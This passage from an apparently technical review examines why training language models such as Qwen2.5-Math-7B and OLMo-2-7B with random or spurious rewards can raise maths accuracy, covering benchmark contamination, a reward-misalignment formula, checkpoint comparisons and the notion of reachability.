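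A second intervention strengthened or weakened ten neurons in a layer. At layer 18, weakening them lowered accuracy by 3.8 points and strengthening them raised it by 4.4, with no consistent effect on LiveMathBench. However, the researchers chose the neurons partly by whether they promote tokens in the correct answer, so weakening them should lower accuracy whether the model remembers the answer or works it out. A sweep over all 28 layers looks noisy, with scores above 50% in early, middle and late layers. Those scores move in steps of 2.5 points, as they would on a set of 40 questions.

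In the most selective intervention, a classifier at layer 19 judged whether each problem looked leaked, and the program weakened 50 neurons only if it did. This happened on 79 of 128 newly solved MATH-500 problems, and the model then got 19 of the 128 wrong. It never happened on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, so those scores didn't change. That is reassuring if the method is used to audit suspicious gains, but it also means the intervention was never tested on those problems. The 128 problems were chosen because the model had solved them, so any disturbance could only lower its accuracy. Weakening 50 random neurons on the same problems would show how much of the loss is specific to the proposed mechanism. Taken at face value, the result links 15% of the newly solved problems to recall, while the model still solved the other 85%.

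### What contamination leaves over

Chen and colleagues reply that contamination can't account for the gains, because random rewards also helped a distilled Llama model and QwQ-32B but did not bring similar gains to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may be contaminated too. They acknowledge that both the Llama model's base and its teacher show contamination on MATH-500, which weakens that result. The Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B result is stronger evidence, because if that model has also seen the test problems, then having seen them isn't enough to produce a gain.

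Other results support that point. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the version tuned to follow instructions, gained only marginally from random rewards in the Fudan group's runs. A study described in Gupta and Joshi's survey reversed the rewards for a share of the training questions. With 40% reversed, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500. With 50% reversed, rewards no longer favour correct answers on average, and the study found no learning even though the contamination was the same.

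Mao and colleagues found that two checkpoints of one OLMo model responded very differently to training on identical rollouts with random rewards, so the effect depends on what the model had already learned, which could be stored answers or general skills. Gao and colleagues' model was pretrained without the test problems and improved after entropy minimisation. Training that model with random rewards would test whether contamination explains the gains more directly than newly generated arithmetic problems do.

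Contamination is a good explanation for why spurious rewards help Qwen2.5-Math-7B more on MATH-500 than on newer tests. It doesn't explain what changes the weights, or why a model that can recall so many answers scored so low before training. Liu and colleagues found that the chat template lowers the model's score, and it appears to suppress recall too. Given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the untrained model gave the right answer 53.6% of the time without the template and 20.2% with it. Random-reward training could therefore restore recall as well as ordinary problem-solving. Repeating this test with the template, before and after random-reward training, would show how much of the restored accuracy is recall.

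## Comparisons across models and pretraining checkpoints

Most of the evidence so far comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. If random rewards strengthen something this model learned in pretraining, models with a different training history should respond differently. Researchers have tested this on other model families and on copies of a single model saved at different points in its training.

### Other Qwen, Llama and OLMo models

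Shao and colleagues trained eight general-purpose models on the same data with the same rewards. Two were Qwen2.5 models, two were versions of OLMo2-7B, and four were Llama 3 models in two sizes, each with and without instruction tuning.

Both Qwen2.5 models improved clearly under all the non-random rewards, even incorrect labels. Random rewards helped less reliably, especially in smaller models. The OLMo models stayed roughly flat under spurious rewards and improved substantially only with true labels. Most Llama runs with spurious rewards stayed flat or got worse, and Chen and colleagues describe the base Llama models as reliably getting worse under random rewards. Among the mathematics models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained from random rewards, but only after about 100 steps and by just 4.9 points on the AMC problems.

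Shao and colleagues suggest that models in a family behave alike because their pretraining data are similar, and that larger models retain more knowledge that training can bring out. The models also differed in their prompts. The Qwen2.5-Math models received their official system prompt, which lowers the 7B model's score, while the others received none, so the Qwen2.5-Math models had an easy way to improve that the others may have lacked. But the prompt can't explain the whole difference between families, because the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also had no system prompt and still improved when the labels were wrong.

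The same divide appeared with two other methods. Wang and colleagues' method trains on a single problem, and the other rewards the model for agreeing with its own majority answer on the test questions. Both consistently helped Qwen models but, with few exceptions, did not help the others. Models that had already been trained with reinforcement learning improved very little under nearly every reward.

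### Whether stronger models gain more

Chen and colleagues argue that whether random rewards help a model depends on how well it already does on the training problems. Their most useful comparison is within the Llama family. Unlike the base Llama models, R1-Distill-Llama-8B improved about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B. DeepSeek's fine-tuning must have changed how the model responds to random rewards. It also changed the model's accuracy and the style and length of its answers, so the comparison doesn't show which of these changes was responsible.

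QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model from Qwen's developers, made steady early gains on the past AIME problems, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance had fluctuated without a clear trend. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve comparably. These results fit the argument, but the two reasoning models were limited to 8,192 tokens per rollout. Such models can write very long answers, and an answer cut off at the limit usually scores zero. Some of their gain could therefore come from finishing sooner. Comparing the share of unfinished answers before and after training would help show whether it did.

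Strength alone also can't be enough for a model to improve. The models that had already been through reinforcement learning hardly improved in Shao and colleagues' runs, though they were presumably stronger than the base models they came from.

### The reward-misalignment model

Chen and colleagues explain why a model's strength should matter by calculating how much signal correct rollouts lose when coin tosses set the rewards. Suppose $n_c$ of the $G$ rollouts in a group are correct. With true rewards, the correct rollouts' rewards, each minus the group's mean reward, add up to $n_c(1-n_c/G)$. This sum measures how strongly the update favours correct rollouts as a class. The "damage", $\Delta$, is this sum minus the corresponding sum with coin-toss rewards.

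Let $g$ be the number of correct rollouts that get a 0, and $f$ the number of wrong rollouts that get a 1. The published definition then simplifies to

$$\Delta = \left(1-\frac{n_c}{G}\right)g+\frac{n_c}{G}\,f$$

Suppose 12 of 16 rollouts are correct. With true rewards, the advantages of the correct rollouts would sum to 3. Random rewards lower that sum by 0.25 for each correct rollout that gets a 0 and by 0.75 for each wrong one that gets a 1. If the coin gives a 0 to seven correct rollouts and a 1 to three wrong ones, the damage is $1.75+2.25=4$. The sum falls to −1, so the update discourages correct rollouts overall.

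Averaged over all possible tosses, the damage and its variance are

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta]=\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G},\qquad \text{Var}(\Delta)=\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{4G}$$

For groups of 16, these formulas give the following values.

| Correct rollouts | Total under true rewards | Average total under random rewards | Expected damage | Standard deviation of damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.87 |
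| 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.87 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models suffer less damage and are therefore more likely to improve, but the formula supports this only in comparison with models of middling accuracy. It is symmetric around an accuracy of one half, so a model that gets 4 of 16 right has the same expected damage as one that gets 12 right.

The variance does fit the observation that training curves were smoother for models that started near 70% accuracy than for those near 50%. By the same formula, curves should also be smooth at low accuracy, but the runs on past AIME problems suggest otherwise. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved about 13% to 18% of the 2024 AIME problems in the Fudan group's tests, or two to three attempts in 16. The expected damage would then be between 1.75 and 2.4, less than for a model with 12 correct rollouts, but accuracy in the AIME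 runs resembled a random walk.

Another theorem shows that when a model is strong enough that most rollouts are correct, groups with more unrewarded correct rollouts than rewarded wrong ones account for at least as much damage as groups with the reverse. This is mostly because a strong model has more correct rollouts that random rewards can mislabel. When each error is weighted by the damage it does, unrewarded correct rollouts and rewarded wrong ones contribute equally at every level of accuracy, $n_c(G-n_c)/2G$ each (calculated from the definition).

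The larger problem is that less damage doesn't explain why accuracy would rise. By the zero-average argument, the expected damage is always the entire signal that true rewards would have supplied, as the table shows. A strong model loses less only because it had less to learn from true rewards.

### One model at 37 points in its training

Comparing model families can't isolate a cause because the families differ in too many ways. Mao and colleagues instead compared published checkpoints of one model, OLMo-2-7B. They used 25 from pretraining, which covered 3,896 billion tokens of mostly web text, and 12 from mid-training, a later stage of up to 50 billion tokens of more carefully chosen material.

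For the main test, they generated 1,000 school-level word problems from templates and kept 200 for evaluation. The problems were new, so memorized answers are unlikely to explain any gain. From each checkpoint, they started four runs with true rewards and eight with random ones. Each run lasted 500 steps, with four rollouts for one question per step and answers limited to 96 tokens. Clipping almost never took effect. In an earlier set of runs it never did, yet 5 of 15 runs with random rewards and groups of four gained more than 10 points.

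Mao and colleagues describe three stages. A checkpoint is dormant if neither true nor random rewards help much, receptive if only true rewards do, and autodidactic, or self-taught, if both do. They illustrate the stages with three checkpoints. The true-reward gain in the last row is calculated from their individual runs.

| Stage | Checkpoint | Starting accuracy | Mean gain, true rewards | Mean gain, random rewards |
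|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant | 34 billion tokens | 0.5% | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Receptive | End of pretraining | 2.5% | +79.5 | +4.3 |
| Autodidactic | 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 13.5% | +85.9 | +26.8 |

The change from dormant to receptive is clear, since true rewards did almost nothing for the earliest checkpoints but usually produced very large gains by late pretraining. The random-reward results for all twelve mid-training checkpoints give much less consistent evidence of an autodidactic stage. Most of the mean changes below are calculated from the published scores.

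| Mid-training tokens (billions) | Starting accuracy | Mean change | Runs that improved, of 8 | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.5% | +26.8 | 6 | 77.5% |
| 9 | 19.0% | +3.6 | 3 | 78.0% |
| 13 | 19.0% | −11.8 | 1 | 20.0% |
| 17 | 19.5% | −8.3 | 2 | 28.5% |
| 21 | 26.0% | +13.3 | 3 | 89.5% |
| 26 | 23.5% | −8.8 | 2 | 32.5% |
| 30 | 15.5% | +1.0 | 3 | 51.5% |
| 34 | 14.5% | +9.4 | 6 | 40.5% |
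| 38 | 21.0% | +1.5 | 3 | 82.0% |
| 42 | 11.5% | +20.4 | 5 | 81.5% |
| 47 | 18.5% | +3.4 | 3 | 67.5% |
| 50 | 20.5% | −6.7 | 2 | 23.5% |

The average gain over these 96 runs was 3.7 points, although only 39 runs ended above their starting score and 56 ended below it. The average gain over the 200 random-reward runs from pretraining checkpoints was 1.3 points.

The average gain from random-reward training was only about 2.4 points larger for mid-training checkpoints than for pretraining checkpoints. The mid-training checkpoints finished 17.3 points higher on average, but they had started 14.9 points higher.

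The range of outcomes changed far more than the average. None of the 200 runs from pretraining ended at 50% or higher, compared with 15 of the 96 from mid-training. Another 20 mid-training runs reached 50% at some evaluation but ended below it. The mid-training checkpoints make large gains possible, perhaps because mid-training included problems in the style of GSM8K, which the synthetic test imitates.

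### Averages and best runs

The main charts in Mao and colleagues' paper plot the best run for each checkpoint, which makes random rewards look much more effective than they usually were. After 38 billion tokens of mid-training, for example, the best run reached 82.0%, but the average gain was 1.5 points.

Choosing the best run requires an answer key, so it also reintroduces information that random rewards were meant to exclude. Mao and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, where they calculate that a choice among eight runs conveys at most $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits and add that a single bit is enough to choose between a perfect model and a poor one.

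The gap between the best and average results is even larger on another of the paper's tasks, which asks where invented people live and supplies the necessary facts in the prompt. The best random-reward runs from two mid-training checkpoints reached 81.0%, which the paper presents as similar to the pattern in arithmetic. But on average, random rewards lowered accuracy at all four mid-training checkpoints tested, by 7 to 37 points (calculated from the individual scores). On Python programming problems, the average gain never exceeded 2.4 points.

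Two other models gave mixed results. The last checkpoint of SmolLM2-1.7B reached 54% and 78% in its two runs with true rewards but stayed below 8% in every run with random ones. OLMo-3-7B's average fell under random rewards at three of its four checkpoints. At the other one, late in mid-training, the average rose from 30.0% to 47.7%, and four of the eight runs gained more than 10 points.

The scores also depend heavily on how the grading program finds an answer. The main rule accepts several forms and, if it finds none, takes the last number in the response. A stricter rule requires the answer on a separate line after a marker, the format specified in the prompt. All 15 high-scoring random-reward runs fall below 50% under the strict rule, and 11 score zero. The strict rule understates what these models can do because it rejects correct answers that lack the marker.

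The main grading rule can also understate what a checkpoint can do before reinforcement learning. Some checkpoints answer the question and then invent another, and the grading program may take the answer to the invented question instead. When Mao and colleagues ignored everything from the invented question onwards, the starting score of the last pretraining checkpoint rose from 2.5% to 41.5%, while that of the first mid-training checkpoint barely changed, from 13.5% to 14.5%. The "receptive" pretraining checkpoint could therefore already solve many of the problems, and part of its large gain from true rewards probably came from learning to stop after answering.

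### Two checkpoints trained on the same rollouts

Chen and colleagues' explanation depends on the rollouts that a model produces. Mao and colleagues tested whether the model trained on those rollouts also matters, in the experiment used earlier to show how much results vary between runs. They collected rollouts from the last pretraining checkpoint and the first mid-training checkpoint, then trained both checkpoints on each set. For each set, both checkpoints saw the same text and coin tosses, so the same rollouts were mislabelled. They used no clipping and repeated the experiment 16 times.

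| Source of the rollouts | Checkpoint trained | Mean gain, main score | Score without invented questions, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Pretraining | +0.6 | 41.5% → 28.8% |
| Pretraining | Mid-training | +4.5 | 14.5% → 38.4% |
| Mid-training | Pretraining | +2.9 | 41.5% → 21.2% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | +13.7 | 14.5% → 39.3% |

On the main score, the mid-training checkpoint gained more on average from both sets of rollouts, but the evidence that it improves more reliably is weak. With rollouts from the pretraining checkpoint, it did better than the other learner in only 6 of the 16 repetitions and worse in 9, and its higher average depends heavily on a single run that reached 80.0%. With its own rollouts, it did better in 11 of 16.

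Of the six statistical tests Mao and colleagues had planned, only one remained significant after correction for multiple testing. It compared how far scores moved in either direction. With rollouts from the pretraining checkpoint, the mid-training learner's score moved by 13.6 points on average, compared with 1.8 for the pretraining learner. The learner therefore affects how far accuracy moves, but it is uncertain whether it affects the chance of improvement.

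Without the invented questions (last column), the pretraining checkpoint got worse and the mid-training checkpoint improved a great deal, but only to 38% or 39%, slightly below where the pretraining checkpoint had started. Random rewards may therefore have only restored an ability that early mid-training had disrupted, much as they seem to help Qwen2.5-Math-7B overcome its default prompt. This reading is tentative because Mao and colleagues have not validated the second scoring rule and present it only as a check.

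### Questions made of random tokens

In a second control, Mao and colleagues changed the training questions. They trained the last mid-training checkpoint with random rewards on five kinds of text and tested every run on the same word problems. For four of the five, they kept an instruction to solve the maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. For the fifth, the whole prompt was random tokens. Before this training, the checkpoint scored 20.5% on the word problems.

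| Training text | Runs | Mean final score | Runs that gained over 10 points | Runs that ended at 5% or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and word problems | 32 | 14.0% | 3 | 15 |
| Instruction and word problems with shuffled words | 16 | 15.6% | 2 | 6 |
| Instruction and unrelated exam questions | 16 | 23.3% | 2 | 1 |
| Instruction and random tokens | 32 | 17.5% | 4 | 8 |
| Random tokens only | 32 | 20.4% | 0 | 0 |

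Mao and colleagues emphasise that one run with the instruction and random tokens reached 68.5%, while no run without the instruction ended above 23%. They conclude that the prompt can bring out useful behaviour for training to reinforce, even when it contains no problem to solve. On average, though, random-token questions did not help with or without the instruction, and the mean with it fell by 3 points. Four runs gained more than 10 points with the instruction and none did without it, but chance could easily produce that difference (p = 0.125).

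The difference in how much the scores moved is much clearer. They changed by an average of 12.6 points, up or down, with the instruction and 1.1 points without it. A simple explanation is that the test questions use the same instruction, so training on prompts that contain it changes how the model answers them, for better or worse. Training on bare random tokens changed the weights by a similar amount but hardly affected the answers to word problems. The two sets of random tokens also differed in other ways, since the set without the instruction contained no digits or words such as "answer".

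Real word problems produced the lowest average and the most collapses, and did significantly worse than unrelated exam questions even after correction for multiple testing. If random rewards worked by letting the model practise useful steps, we would expect relevant problems to help most.

Results from the same control on two other base models are consistent with the divide between families. With the instruction and random tokens, Qwen2.5-7B gained 6.6 points on average over eight runs, and four of them gained more than 10 points. Llama-3.1-8B lost 8.9 points on average, and three of its eight runs ended at 5% or below. Neither average is precise, because each model had only eight runs and the results varied widely.

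### What random rewards can reveal

Mao and colleagues propose using random rewards as a probe, a way to find out what a model could learn to do without telling it which answers are right. The basis for this is a theorem about information. Let $R_t$ be the reward at step $t$, $C_t$ the correctness of the rollout, $X_t$ the question and $H_t$ everything that happened earlier in training. If each reward is an independent coin toss, then

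$$I(R_t;\,C_t\mid H_t,X_t)=0$$

The symbol $I$ denotes mutual information, and a value of zero means that the reward gives no clue to whether the rollout is correct.

The theorem also covers the whole run. If two runs have the same starting weights and random draws but different answer keys, their first rollouts and coin tosses are identical, so their first updates are too. The same holds at every later step, so the runs finish with the same weights, and the answer key affects only the final model's measured score.

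This shows that no knowledge of the right answers enters through the reward. It doesn't show that the model already had the complete ability before training, because a model can still learn from the prompts and from its own text. Nor does it imply that accuracy should stay the same on average. For a smooth measure of performance $f$, a small random update $\hat g$ with average zero and step size $\eta$ changes it on average by

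$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(\theta+\eta\hat g)-f(\theta)\big]\approx\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\text{tr}\big(\nabla^2 f(\theta)\,C(\theta)\big)$$

Here $C$ describes how strongly the updates disturb the weights in each direction, and $\nabla^2 f$ how performance curves in those directions. Random steps raise performance on average if it mostly curves upwards, as it does at the bottom of a valley, and lower it if it mostly curves downwards. This makes more precise the earlier suggestion that many small disturbances could help a model whose starting score is unusually low. The formula applies to plain gradient steps, so it can't predict the outcome of these runs, which used AdamW.

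The paper's central concept is reachability, which is the best average performance that any permitted training method could achieve from a given checkpoint:

$$\text{Reach}_B(\theta_0)=\sup_{\mathcal A}\ \mathbb{E}\big[J(\mathcal A_B(\theta_0))\big]$$

$J$ is accuracy, $B$ is the training budget, and $\mathcal A$ ranges over methods that never use the answer key. Training with random rewards is one such method, so its average gain, rather than the best of eight runs, is a lower bound on the reachable gain. The average gain was negative at four of the twelve mid-training checkpoints, so the bound is uninformative there because leaving the model untrained would do better.

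Mao and colleagues also say they have proved that true rewards help at least as much as random ones, and that the three stages follow from this. Their inequality doesn't establish that, because it compares random rewards with the best method that ignores the answer key, and training with true rewards uses the key. The ordering is plausible and mostly agrees with their data, but it is an empirical finding.

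OLMo-2-7B had the same accuracy, 3.5%, after 462 billion and 839 billion tokens of pretraining. Reinforcement learning with true rewards then raised the earlier checkpoint's accuracy by 1.8 points on average and the later one's by 27.6 (calculated from four runs each). The checkpoints evidently differed in something that affects later training and that current accuracy doesn't measure. "Reachability" is a useful name for this difference, but it doesn't explain why the later checkpoint improved more, because it means how much a model can improve.

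An explanation would have to identify a property that researchers can measure before training. The two checkpoints matched only when each gave its single most likely answer. If the later one produced correct answers more often when sampled, training with true rewards would have had more correct answers to reinforce. For random rewards, starting accuracy predicts the gain poorly. Among the twelve mid-training checkpoints, those with lower starting scores tended to gain more, with a correlation of about −0.5, but twelve points are too few to establish a trend. Pass@k and the share of responses that run on into an invented question are better candidates, and researchers could measure both on the published checkpoints and compare them with the recorded gains.
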